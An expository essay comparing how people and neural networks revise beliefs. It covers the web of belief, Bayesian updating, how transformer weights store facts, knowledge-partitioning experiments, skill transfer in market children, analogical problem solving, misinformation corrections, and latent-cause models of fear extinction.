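# Compartmentalised Knowledge and Belief Revision in People and AI Systems

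## Beliefs, evidence and what a neural network stores

Belief revision means changing a belief in response to new information, along with the other beliefs that depend on it. People give up some beliefs at the first contrary sign and hold others against a good deal of evidence. They can also rely on a piece of knowledge in one setting while ignoring it in another. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, store what they have learned differently from people. Training writes all of it into one large shared set of numbers. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have each studied part of this subject, and they sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

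Philosophers generally use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be the case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). A belief can be mundane (that one has a head, that a mug is on the desk) and need not be on the person's mind at the time. Most philosophers of mind think of a belief as a stored representation that the believer can call up for inference and action. Dispositionalists instead understand belief as a pattern of actual and possible behaviour. The entry imagines an alien, Rudolfo, who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. A dispositionalist would say Rudolfo believes that a field goal is worth three points because he acts and answers accordingly, whatever is going on inside his head.

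On that view, a language model can believe something in a modest sense if it answers questions and draws conclusions as though the thing were true, and keeps doing so when the wording changes. Language models may not meet even this standard. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that a model trained on the writing of many authors might imitate a different believer in each context, or might be closer to a database, in which case any contradictions are the fault of the people who built it. Developers train chatbots further to give truthful and consistent answers, which pushes them towards a single outlook, but Hase and colleagues could not say how far.

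A compartment is a body of knowledge that someone uses in some contexts but does not consult in others where it is relevant. For example, a doctor who tells patients every week that antibiotics do nothing against a virus might take leftover antibiotics for a cold. The doctor still remembers this fact but does not think of it at home. Some psychologists and philosophers think that all human belief is stored in separate fragments of this kind, which is a much stronger claim than that compartments sometimes occur.

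### Core beliefs and certain beliefs

The best-known picture of how beliefs fit together comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, whose *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) described all human knowledge as a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When an experience conflicts with the fabric, something has to change, but many different changes would resolve the conflict. Suppose someone believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, walks down it and sees none. They could give up that belief, decide that they were hallucinating, or even revise the laws of logic. Nearly everyone would give up the belief, because that disturbs their other beliefs least. Quine placed statements like the one about the houses near the edge of the fabric and the laws of physics and logic near the centre, but insisted that "no statement is immune to revision". For example, some physicists and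 philosophers had proposed dropping the law of the excluded middle (that a statement or its negation must be true) to simplify quantum mechanics. The name "web of belief" came later, from a book that Quine wrote with J. S. Ullian.

In these terms, a core belief is one that many other beliefs depend on, so giving it up would force widespread changes. A peripheral belief can change with little effect on the rest.

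Whether a belief is core or peripheral doesn't depend on how sure the believer is. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Science of Belief*, give the example of a person who believes that they are wearing a green shirt. The person may be as sure of this as of anything. If they then notice that they are standing under a coloured light and that the shirt is blue, they change that belief and almost no others. The belief was peripheral, even though the person was certain or nearly certain of it. A historian might think, with perhaps 70% confidence, that a manuscript dates from the twelfth century, and have worked out from that date who wrote it, who paid for it and which other manuscripts copied it. The date is a core belief for this historian, even though they are not certain of it.

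A belief's centrality is easy to confuse with how strongly a person holds it. In the traditional web of belief, as Porot and Mandelbaum describe it, a belief's position also shows how strongly the person holds it. Quine's own account of the centre is weaker, claiming only that no particular experience bears on the statements there much more than on others. Porot and Mandelbaum also use "core belief" in their own sense, for beliefs that make up a person's sense of who they are, such as the belief that they are a good or reasonable person. Attachment to such beliefs often accompanies centrality but is a separate property, so researchers who measure resistance to change have to state which of these properties they varied.

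Logicians have tried to state exact rules for revising a web of beliefs. The dominant theory is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences together with everything that follows from them. Revision adds a new sentence and removes whatever would contradict it. Gärdenfors proposed choosing what to remove by an order of "epistemic entrenchment", in which the beliefs most useful for inquiry are given up last. A law of nature therefore outlasts a single observed fact, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). In this idealised theory, the set already contains every conclusion that follows from it, so AGM cannot represent someone like the doctor with the leftover antibiotics, whose knowledge is compartmentalised.

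### How far evidence should move a belief

AGM deals in full belief: a sentence is in the set or out of it. For degrees of confidence the usual standard is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 99% confidence means odds of 99 to 1, and 50% means 1 to 1. The rule is then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

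where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose two people read a report that is ten times more likely to appear if a claim is false than if it is true, a likelihood ratio of 1/10. The first reader was 99% sure of the claim, so their odds fall from 99:1 to 9.9:1, or about 91% confidence. The second was 50% sure, so their odds fall from 1:1 to 1:10, or about 9%. The first reader's confidence drops by eight percentage points and the second's by forty-one, although both readers' odds are divided by ten. A second independent report of the same strength would bring the first reader to just under 50%, and a third to about 9%. A reader who started at exactly 100% would never move, because infinite odds divided by ten are still infinite.

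So slow revision can be rational. Someone who sees the first reader stay above 90% after a damaging report can't tell from that alone whether the reader is stubborn, because that depends on how good the reasons for the 99% were.

It also depends on what else the reader believes, because background beliefs fix the likelihood ratio. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with an old puzzle about ravens. Someone who wants to know whether all ravens are black, and has seen only black ones, comes across a green apple. If the apple was the last unexamined object in the world, the question is settled. If billions of objects remain, the apple is almost no evidence. Two people who disagree about how many objects remain can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple. Similarly, a language model's surprising answer after an update may come from a faulty revision or from a reasonable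 one that started from unusual background beliefs. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on updating models that had checked which was the case.

Resistance is irrational when a person's odds move less than their own view of the evidence requires, or move the wrong way. It is also irrational when the wish to keep a belief decides how good the evidence looks. A fair test is to imagine that the same report had supported the claim. If the reader would then have praised its rigour, they are not judging the report on its quality. Porot and Mandelbaum think people normally treat beliefs about themselves this way, while something nearer to Bayes' rule governs beliefs they hold dispassionately. They grant that in some situations even a good Bayesian would become more extreme after seeing mixed evidence. A person can also update one belief correctly but fail to revise a related one, as the historian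 may accept a new date for the manuscript and go on naming the old author.

Bayes' rule has no separate term for how central a belief is. Under the rule, a core belief resists revision only to the extent that it is probable. It often is, because each of its consequences that has been independently confirmed counts as evidence for it. If a core belief resists revision more than its probability can explain, the extra resistance comes from something other than evidence. That resistance can still be reasonable, because reworking everything that depends on a belief takes time. Hase and colleagues note that an agent that spent all its effort on keeping its beliefs coherent would never get anything else done.

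### What the weights hold

A neural network is, in effect, a long series of arithmetic operations. It takes its input as numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights or parameters, adds up the results and applies some simple functions, repeating this through many layers until it has an output. The network learns its weights through training, most commonly by a procedure called backpropagation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism, this procedure needs a large set of example inputs with the desired output for each. For every example, it compares the network's output with the desired one, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the desired output is whatever comes next. Developers can later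 continue training on new material, which they call finetuning.

A network with two weights can show why one weight helps store many facts. The network multiplies its first input by the first weight and its second input by the second weight, then adds the results. Question A is encoded as the inputs (1, 1), and its right answer is 4. Question B is encoded as (1, −1), and its right answer is 2. With weights of 3 and 1, the network gives both right answers, since 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2. Both answers are stored in both weights, so it makes no sense to ask which weight contains the answer to A.

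Suppose the answer to B changes to 6. Training on B alone raises the first weight by 2 and lowers the second by 2, giving 5 and −1. The network now gives 6 for B and still gives 4 for A. The answer to A is unchanged because of how the questions were coded. The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) don't overlap, in the sense that multiplying them term by term and adding gives zero. If B had been coded as (1, 0), the original weights would have given 3 for B. Training B up to 5 would then have raised the first weight from 3 to 5 and changed the answer to A from 4 to 6, even though the network wasn't trained on A. Because the questions share weights, training on one can affect the answer to another. Researchers call this interference when it does harm, and transfer when earlier learning helps with a new task.

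The toy model is a linear associative memory. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces the method of storing patterns through correlations in the weights back to work from 1972. Hinton (1986) gave the classic statement of the general idea that a network represents each thing as a pattern of activity spread over many computing elements, and that each element helps to represent many things.

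Present-day language models are transformers, which turn each word or word-piece into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and then process these lists in further layers. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, measured how small a transformer could be and still memorise a given set of made-up facts, each of the form "Paris is the capital of France". For 49,920 facts, the processing layers needed only 4,617 weights, and every question passed through them. That count excludes the table of embeddings, which held about 99% of all the weights. With the table included, the models had roughly six weights per fact and stored about two bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) had also measured about two bits per weight in models trained on invented biographies, while Morris and colleagues (2026) had reported about 3.6 using random sequences.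 Facts shared weights in the table too, since an entity's row of numbers was used for all three facts about that entity and for any fact to which it was the answer.

It is less settled where a network stores a given fact. On the common account, the processing layers work as an associative memory, a vastly larger version of the toy. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, found another arrangement in small transformers trained on artificial facts. Each person's embedding was approximately the sum of the codes for their birthplace, occupation and other attributes, all held in the same numbers, and the next layer selected the one needed to answer the question. To test this, they froze that layer and gave the network suitably rebuilt embeddings for an entirely new set of facts. It answered correctly without retraining, so the layer had learned to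 select answers rather than store the facts. Their evidence from full-sized language models is only preliminary. On either account, an engineer could not alter one fact alone by changing a single weight.

Another way to get a new fact into a model's answers is to put it in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the question. A model given an article about yesterday's election can name the winner, even if its training ended a year ago. Its weights have not changed, so without the article it goes back to its old answer. A model can use text in the prompt after a single reading, whereas training needs repetition. Basareh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models stored about two bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times and only one bit after 100. But a change to the weights applies to every later user and question. Model editing is the attempt to make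 such a change for one chosen fact, so that a model that used to name a singer's previous album now names the latest.

Deciding what should happen to everything else the model holds about the singer is the old problem of belief revision. Philosophers have long argued over whether beliefs are more like sentences or more like a map. If a mountain is moved north on a map, its distance from the coast and the direction of the path to it change too, but correcting one sentence about the mountain leaves every other sentence unchanged until somebody works out the consequences. A network's weights are neither sentences nor a map. In the toy, whether changing B altered the answer to A depended on how the two questions happened to be coded, not on whether A logically depended on B. Hase and colleagues raise the same worry about real models. A few steps of training make one output more probable, but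 it is unclear why that should amount to rationally updating what the model knows.

These differences are the basis for the usual contrast between people and networks, but it is unclear whether that contrast is accurate. According to it, people keep their knowledge in compartments and guard their core beliefs, so new information seldom does much damage to what they know but often improves it too little. A network has a single store, where new learning spreads everywhere and can erase the old. Yet people also lose old knowledge when they learn new things, and language models give contradictory answers to the same question in different words.

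## Knowledge that is used only in the setting where it was learned

People also give contradictory answers, and psychologists can produce such contradictions in the laboratory by changing a detail that is irrelevant to the question. They call the underlying pattern knowledge partitioning. The learner is given a task that is too complicated to learn quickly as a whole. Each part of the task appears with a particular feature of the setting, such as a label or a colour, that doesn't reveal the right answer. The learner works out a simple rule for each part and uses the feature to choose between the rules. This works as long as each part appears in its usual setting. When a problem from one part appears in the setting of another, the learner applies the wrong rule, even though they know the right one and use it elsewhere.

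The first evidence came from experienced firefighters. A bushfire tends to spread uphill and with the wind, so when the wind blows downhill, the fire's direction depends on how strong the wind is. In *Knowledge partitioning*, Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) asked experts to predict the spread of simulated fires. The experts were usually accurate but made large errors when wind and slope were opposed. In a second experiment, the researchers described some fires as ones to be controlled and others as back-burns, which firefighters light in the path of an advancing fire to starve it of fuel. A fire's purpose does not affect how it spreads. Yet in identical physical conditions, the experts predicted that a back-burn would climb the slope against the wind and that a fire to be controlled would run downhill with it, so they were right in only one of the two contexts. Novices did not show this dependence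 on context.

The label had been useful to the firefighters at work. Crews light back-burns only in light winds, when slope tends to determine where the fire goes, while most fires that need controlling occur in strong winds. Someone with a separate rule of thumb for each kind of fire will therefore usually be right. In the experiment, though, the firefighters were given the wind and slope, so they didn't need the label. Perhaps they inferred something from it that the description left out, such as gusts. Because they had built up their knowledge over years on the job, the experiment couldn't show how the two rules had become separate.

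### Learning two rules for one task

Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang (2002) taught a simplified version of the fire problem to non-experts. As a downhill wind strengthens, it first slows a fire's climb up a slope, then, past the point where wind and slope balance, drives the fire downhill faster and faster. A graph of the fire's speed against wind speed is therefore U-shaped. Participants learned this curve one labelled point at a time. The label "back-burn" appeared mostly on the falling half of the curve, and "to be controlled" mostly on the rising half.

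The participants then made predictions under both labels. Under each label, their predictions closely resembled those of control participants who had learned only the half of the curve taught under that label. Learning the rising half under one label gave them little or no help in predicting it under the other.

The label in these experiments still described a kind of fire, but Yang and Lewandowsky (2004), in *Knowledge partitioning in categorization*, used a cue with no such meaning. Participants sorted rectangles, each with a vertical bar inside, into two categories. In simplified numbers, a rectangle belonged to category A if its height minus the bar's distance from the left edge was between −100 and 100, and to category B otherwise. During training, all the rectangles near the lower limit appeared in one colour, say green, and all those near the upper limit in another, say red. Half the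 rectangles of each colour belonged to each category, so colour alone did not predict the category, but it did indicate which limit mattered. A learner could get every training item right with two short rules: a green rectangle is an A if the difference is above −100, and a red one is an A if the difference is below 100.

A rectangle with a difference of 200 belongs to B. The red rule gives B, but the green rule gives A, because 200 is above −100. Many participants switched categories in this way when only the colour changed. Yang and Lewandowsky (2003), in *Context gated knowledge partitioning in categorization*, had found the same in four experiments that used numbers instead of shapes. For the people who partitioned, what they demonstrably knew in one context did not affect their answers in the other.

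Roughly a third of participants in these experiments partitioned completely. A slightly larger group ignored the context and learned both limits, and the researchers could not identify the strategy of the rest. The same research group found less partitioning in 2006, when it ran the task with several kinds of shape on 119 volunteers. Of the 100 who did better than chance by the end of training, most (58) applied both limits whatever the colour, 14 partitioned completely, 17 partitioned in one colour but not the other, and 11 had no recognisable strategy. The 14 who partitioned completely reversed their answers outside the limits, but averages hide this. Where colour had an effect, it typically moved the share of A answers by only 20 to 30 percentage points.

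In 2006, researchers tried to find out when partitioning occurs. The difficulty of the task appeared to matter, but it didn't seem to matter whether the rule was easy to put into words or whether people could easily attend to one measurement at a time. Participants learned the categories fastest with plain rectangles that varied in height and width. They scored some ten percentage points higher in training than with the other shapes, and colour had no effect on their answers. The researchers tried to make this version harder by tilting the rectangles ten degrees, but people learned it just as well and still did not reliably partition. They then changed the limits so that the category depended, in effect, on the sum of height and width instead of the difference. Eight of the 21 volunteers failed to beat chance, and partitioning returned among the other 13.

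That is weak evidence, since only three of the 13 partitioned completely and the most direct statistical test narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.052). But the function-learning experiments suggest the same thing. Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang found partitioning when people learned a falling straight line, but not when they learned a rising one, which they did very quickly. People can also partition their knowledge of a task they learn to do well. In *Knowledge partitioning in forecasting*, Yang and Lee had participants predict the position of a target that moved in a wave. Participants learned to do this well, yet some still relied on an accompanying context cue.

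People can also keep using a shortcut after being shown a better method. In *Competing Strategies in Categorization*, Lewandowsky, Kalish and Griffiths (2000) let participants learn to rely on a fairly accurate but imperfect predictor. At various points in training, the researchers used a diagram to reveal a relationship between two other predictors that would have allowed perfect performance. People switch methods in some experiments of this kind and resist switching in others. In *Error-driven knowledge restructuring in categorization*, Kalish, Lewandowsky and Davies explained this difference by arguing that learners switch only if they are dissatisfied with what they know and have an alternative they can use. Someone with partitioned knowledge may never become dissatisfied, because each rule keeps working in its usual setting.

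### A gate and several small experts

Psychologists have modelled partitioning with a "mixture of experts". The experts here are simple rules, each suited to part of a task, and a component called the gate decides how much each rule counts. With two experts, the model's prediction for a problem *x* in a context *c* is

prediction = g₁(c) × f₁(x) + g₂(c) × f₂(x)

where f₁ and f₂ are the two experts' answers, and g₁ and g₂ are the gate's weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke (2004), in *Population of Linear Experts*, proposed a model of this family in which every expert is a straight line. It assumes that people partition their knowledge whenever they face a complex task.

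An invented version of the fire problem shows how this produces contradictory answers. Suppose that a fire's speed falls steadily from 30 in still air to 10 at a wind speed of 20, then climbs back to 30 at a wind speed of 40. One expert has learned the falling line, 30 − x, and the other the rising line, x − 10. At a wind speed of 28 the falling line gives 2 and the rising line gives 18, which is correct. If the label "back-burn" gives the falling line a weight of 0.9 and the rising line 0.1, the prediction is

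0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 18 = 3.6

The label "to be controlled" reverses the weights, so the prediction becomes

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.4

With weights of 1 and 0 the partition would be complete, and the predictions would be 2 and 18.

A gate can also choose between experts based on the problem itself. If it favoured the falling line at wind speeds below 20 and the rising line above 20, the prediction at 28 would be close to 18 under either label. Yang and Lewandowsky found something similar when they simulated a version of the rectangle task in which the colours were random. Their model still divided the task between rules, but it chose the rule by the rectangle's measurements. The contradictions therefore come from a gate that relies on an irrelevant cue, not from having several experts. The gate in these models responds to something visible, whereas in theories of latent causes the learner infers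 a hidden situation and chooses by that.

Gating also limits how far a correction spreads. In the usual version of the model, training adjusts each expert in proportion to its weight. If someone is corrected about a back-burn, the falling line changes nine times as much as the rising one. This largely protects the rising line from interference, but it also means that line gains little from what the person learned about back-burns. Some AI systems use expert modules for similar reasons.

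The main rival model, ALCOVE ("attentional learning covering map"), keeps every training item and its category in a single store. It classifies a new item by its similarity to all the stored ones, and it learns how much attention to give each feature. Yang and Lewandowsky found that ALCOVE could not reproduce the answers of people who partitioned their knowledge.

The layout of the rectangle task suggests why. For a green rectangle with a difference of 200, the most similar stored examples are the red ones just above the upper limit, which belong to B, so the model will tend to answer B. It could answer A only if colour counted for so much that distant green examples outweighed nearby red ones. Training is unlikely to make it weight colour that heavily, because colour doesn't predict the category. ATRIUM, a mixture-of-experts model that combines stored examples with rules, did fit the answers,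 because it learned to associate a different rule with each colour.

ALCOVE's failure counts against only one kind of single store, the kind in which similarity alone decides the answer. An ordinary neural network with enough layers, given the colour as an input, could also learn to answer differently in red and green while keeping everything in shared weights. The experiments show how people's answers depend on context, but not whether the brain keeps the two rules in different places, so they can't settle whether the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments.

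The shape of the experts is also uncertain. According to *Using knowledge partitioning to investigate the psychological plausibility of mixtures of experts*, researchers had used partitioning to argue both that people's minds work like a mixture of experts and that the experts are always straight lines. The second claim needs more evidence than answers that change with context, because two curved rules would produce the same change. People may also differ in which rule they learn. In *A Mixture of Experts in Associative Generalization*, Lee, Lovibond and colleagues used such a model for a task in which an aqua rectangle led to an electric shock and a slightly greener one did not. Some participants then expected shocks from colours similar to the aqua, while others had a stronger expectation of shock the bluer the colour was.

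### Market arithmetic and school arithmetic

Outside the laboratory, researchers do not control which problems people meet in each setting, so it is harder to tell why someone fails to use what they know. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) compared 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi with 471 schoolchildren who had no experience of selling. Most of the working children also went to school.

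In Kolkata, researchers posing as customers approached children selling goods and bought awkward quantities of two items, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15. The child had to work out 16 rupees for the potatoes and 21 for the onions, add them to get 37, and give change from a 200-rupee note. Between 95% and 98% of the 201 children were right by their second try, and most worked in their heads. The researchers then revealed who they were and gave the children a standard school test. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit, although just 13% had left school before the end of the year in which pupils learn this. When they heard a similar division problem instead of reading it, 3% could solve it, so reading was not the obstacle.

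The schoolchildren had the opposite difficulty. In Delhi, 56% of them could do the written division, compared with 15% of the working children. But in a pretend market with a time limit and no paper, only 10% of the schoolchildren gave the right change. The researchers also wrote a word problem they expected both groups to find familiar, about a boy who takes 200 rupees to the market and buys two vegetables. Without paper, 36% of the working children and 1% of the schoolchildren solved it at the first attempt.

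Banerjee and colleagues tested several explanations other than separate bodies of knowledge. Encouraging the working children reduced their stress but did not improve their abstract subtraction. Paying them for correct answers made no detectable difference, and neither did offering schoolchildren tokens to exchange for gifts.

The apparent effect of setting depends on which skills are compared. Long division exaggerates it, because selling vegetables calls for multiplication, addition and subtraction rather than division. Subtraction is a fairer test, since every seller does it to give change. Only 54% of the Kolkata children passed the two-digit subtraction test. The closest comparison used the same numbers in two versions of an addition or multiplication problem, one bare and the other about concrete things, and assigned the versions at random. Working children solved 64% of the bare problems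 and 72% of the concrete ones, while schoolchildren solved 78% and 73%. The differences ran in opposite directions and were far smaller than the headline contrast.

The working children changed their methods with the type of problem. At the stall they often broke a sum into easier pieces, treating 11 × 43 as 10 × 43 plus another 43. In Delhi, only 4% used pen and paper for a hypothetical sale of something they sold themselves. This rose to 29% for two goods in familiar units, 41% when the units were unfamiliar, and 58% when the sum had no concrete context. Banerjee and colleagues think the children did badly on abstract problems because they turned to school procedures they had never mastered. This resembles partitioning, since the children had two methods for the same arithmetic and the format of the question led them to the weaker one.

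The schoolchildren seem to have failed for a different reason. Banerjee and colleagues think they knew only the school methods, and knew those poorly. Some worked out 24 × 8 by writing down eight 24s and adding them up, which is too slow for a market. They knew no better method that the setting could have kept them from using. So although skills didn't transfer in either direction, only the working children show much sign of compartmentalised knowledge.

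### When a reminder is enough

Another explanation for failures of transfer is that people could have connected the two settings but lacked only a retrieval cue, something to remind them of what they knew.

The classic evidence comes from *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), in which students were given a problem about a doctor and a stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet. Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would blow up a large force but let small groups pass, so the general sends small groups along many roads to arrive together. Of the students who had the story in front of them and were told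 to use it, 76% solved the tumour problem, compared with 8% of those who had read no story.

In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a memory test, and then tried the tumour problem. Eleven of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might give them a hint solved it (92%). Three of the 15 who were not told this solved it (20%), and Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of those three had used the fortress story. The two groups remembered that story equally well, recalling about 32 and 34 of its 43 components. The groups were small, but Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* later replicated the benefit of a hint.

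According to Novick and Holyoak (1991), using an analogy requires a person to retrieve the earlier problem, match its parts to those of the new one and learn something from the comparison. The hint did not mention the general or explain how an army might be like a ray, so the students had to do the matching themselves, and nearly all of them could. The retrieval explanation is therefore largely right for this task.

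The students' knowledge was still compartmentalised, because without a reminder most of them did not consult relevant knowledge they had. Of the 15 students who received no hint, 12 said it had not occurred to them to use the stories. The difficulty remained even when the memory was fresh. In another version, students started on the tumour problem, stopped to read and recall the fortress story, and went straight back to the tumour problem. Only seven of the 20 solved it on their return, although more did so after a hint.

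People sometimes notice such connections unaided. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who had failed to solve a puzzle improved after coming across an analogous cue, without being told it was relevant. Surface resemblance also helps. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) point out that novices in statistics and programming often use earlier examples as guides, and that spontaneous transfer is much rarer when the two problems come from different fields and look different.

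A missing reminder explains the rectangle experiments less well. Some test items were ones that participants had already practised, so the items themselves should have reminded them of the answer. Yet in the main 2006 experiment, participants wrongly put practised items from beyond the two limits into category A 26% and 39% of the time in the usual colour, and 36% and 56% of the time in the other colour. The other colour may have made the practised items poorer reminders, but this version of the retrieval explanation is hard to distinguish from the gated model, which is also a theory of what determines which knowledge comes to mind.

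Banerjee and colleagues gave some of the market children a hint to think of an abstract problem in concrete terms, and others a hint to use rounding. The first hint changed the share of correct answers by −2 percentage points and the second by +1, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. The hints were brief, and longer teaching might have helped more.

A hint may also fail because the person never learned the idea in a general enough form. *Inflexible Knowledge*, an American Federation of Teachers article for teachers, gives the example of a student who knows from textbook exercises that the order of addition doesn't matter. The student may not recognise that a cash register gives the same total whatever order the cashier enters the goods in. Such a student would need practice with different examples as well as a reminder.

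## Why a correction often leaves the old belief in place

People can compartmentalise a correction too. Someone who learns that a claim is false may remember the correction when asked about it directly, but still rely on the claim when the topic comes up indirectly. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

The standard experiment follows one that Johnson and Seifert published in 1994. Participants read 10 to 15 statements in a row about an event such as a warehouse fire, as *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes. An early statement implies that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire. Some participants later read that the liquids did not cause it, some read no correction, and some never read about the liquids. Everyone then answers questions such as what could have caused the explosions. *Does explaining the origins of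 misinformation improve the effectiveness* reports that people who read the correction rely on the liquids less than people who read no correction, but often more than people who never read about the liquids. Johnson and Seifert found this continued reliance even in people who demonstrably remembered the correction, and later researchers found it in people they had warned that misinformation persists.

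Studies disagree about how much influence survives. *Vaccination against misinformation* reports that retractions usually reduce reliance on the false claim only slightly, and in some experiments not at all. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) pooled results from 6,878 people and found that a large influence remained after a correction, between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. But Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people and found a remaining correlation of only 0.05, or about 0.1 standard deviations. The effect may also depend on what the claim is about. In four earlier experiments, retracted claims about a person had no detectable influence on impressions of that person, but the rating method might have hidden it. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes three more experiments with a task closer to the warehouse story,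 and the evidence remained mixed.

Some of this reliance may be reasonable. *Vaccination against misinformation* also notes that people tend to believe the original claim more than the correction, whoever issues the correction. Under Bayes' rule, someone who doubts a correction should change their belief only slightly. The participants who recalled the correction may not all have believed it. The reasoning clearly fails when someone accepts that the liquids had nothing to do with the fire but still blames them for the explosions.

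### Old theories beneath scientific ones

Old beliefs survive even years of scientific training. Children form their own theories of the world, for example that things are alive if they move. *How Children’s Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* describes evidence against psychologists' earlier view that learning the scientific theory replaces the childish one. When undergraduates have to decide quickly whether things are alive, they are prone to the same mistakes as preschoolers, counting moving objects as alive and living things that stay still as not alive. People with Alzheimer's disease make these mistakes even with plenty of time, and define life by motion. Even healthy elderly people tend to confuse being alive with moving by oneself.

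In *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2012) looked for the same pattern across ten fields, including astronomy, genetics and mechanics. Adults with many years of science education judged whether statements were true or false as quickly as they could. Some statements, such as "the moon revolves around the earth", were true under both the childhood theory and the scientific one. Others, such as "the earth revolves around the sun", had a similar form but were true under only one. People were slower and less accurate on the statements where the theories disagreed.

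This happens to professional scientists too. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations of natural events, including false ones that gave nature a purpose, such as that trees make oxygen so that animals can breathe. Scientists who had to answer quickly accepted more of these false explanations than scientists who could take their time. They remained accurate on the control questions, so the time pressure had not simply made them careless. The scientists accepted fewer false explanations than undergraduates did, but about as many as humanities scholars, so the improvement seems to come from long education in general rather than from training in science.

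Slow answers alone would be weak evidence that two theories coexist, because people may have had less practice with the scientific statements. The errors are stronger evidence because they follow the childish theory. These people had learned the correct theory and normally used it, but they needed time to suppress an initial answer based on the old one.

### One memory or two

The leading computational account of why old knowledge survives comes largely from experiments on fear. An animal hears a tone followed by a shock a few times and starts to freeze whenever it hears the tone. The experimenters then play the tone without the shock until the freezing stops, a procedure called extinction. In the classic model by Rescorla and Wagner, the animal has a single number for how strongly the tone predicts a shock, and extinction reverses the original learning by lowering that number each time the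 tone comes without a shock. But the fear can return with the passage of time (spontaneous recovery), after a shock without the tone (reinstatement), or when the animal goes back to the place where it learned the fear (renewal). At least part of the old memory must therefore have survived extinction.

On the newer account, the animal keeps a separate prediction for each hidden situation that it has inferred, known as a latent cause. When something happens, the animal estimates which cause is responsible. If a familiar cause fits, it revises the memory for that cause. If none fits well, it starts a new memory and largely leaves the old one alone. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, give a version in which the probability of each cause follows Bayes' rule:

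probability of a cause ∝ prior × likelihood

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the probabilities of all the causes add up to 1. The prior depends on whether the cause is old or new:

prior for an old cause = the sum of 1 ÷ (time elapsed) over all earlier events assigned to it

prior for a new cause = α, a small constant

An old cause is therefore more probable the more often and the more recently it has been active. The likelihood depends on how well the cause predicted what happened. Leaving out factors that make little difference here, it is

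likelihood = exp(−(observed − expected)² ÷ 2σ²)

where σ² is the amount of random variation the animal allows for. The bigger the surprise, the smaller the likelihood. The animal then changes each cause's prediction by

learning rate × probability of the cause × (observed − expected)

If there is only ever one cause, this is almost exactly the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

Suppose a rat has heard a tone three times, one time unit apart, each time with a shock of strength 1, and has learned to expect a shock of that strength. Gershman and colleagues counted a day as 20 time units and set α at 0.1, σ² at 0.4 and the learning rate at 0.3. A day later, the prior for the old cause is 1/20 + 1/21 + 1/22 = 0.143, compared with 0.1 for a new cause.

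If the tone now comes without a shock, the likelihood under the old cause is exp(−1 ÷ 0.8) = 0.29. A new cause starts with an expected shock of 0, so its likelihood is 1. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.041 for the old cause and 0.1 for the new one, so the new cause has a probability of 71%. If the tone instead comes with a slightly weaker shock of 0.8, the likelihoods are 0.95 for the old cause and 0.45 for a new one, so the old cause has a probability of 75%.

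At this first step, omitting the shock lowers the old prediction more (by 0.09) than weakening it does (by 0.05), because the error is five times as large. But once the rat has attributed the first tone without a shock to a new cause, that cause's prior jumps to 1 because it was active so recently. At the second tone without a shock, the old cause has a probability of only 4%, so its prediction hardly changes. If the shock weakens gradually instead, the rat attributes the recent events to the old cause, which has a probability of 94% at the second tone, so most of the correction applies to its prediction.

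| Tone on the second day | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt: strength of shock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abrupt: shock the old memory predicts afterwards | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Gradual: strength of shock | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Gradual: shock the old memory predicts afterwards | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

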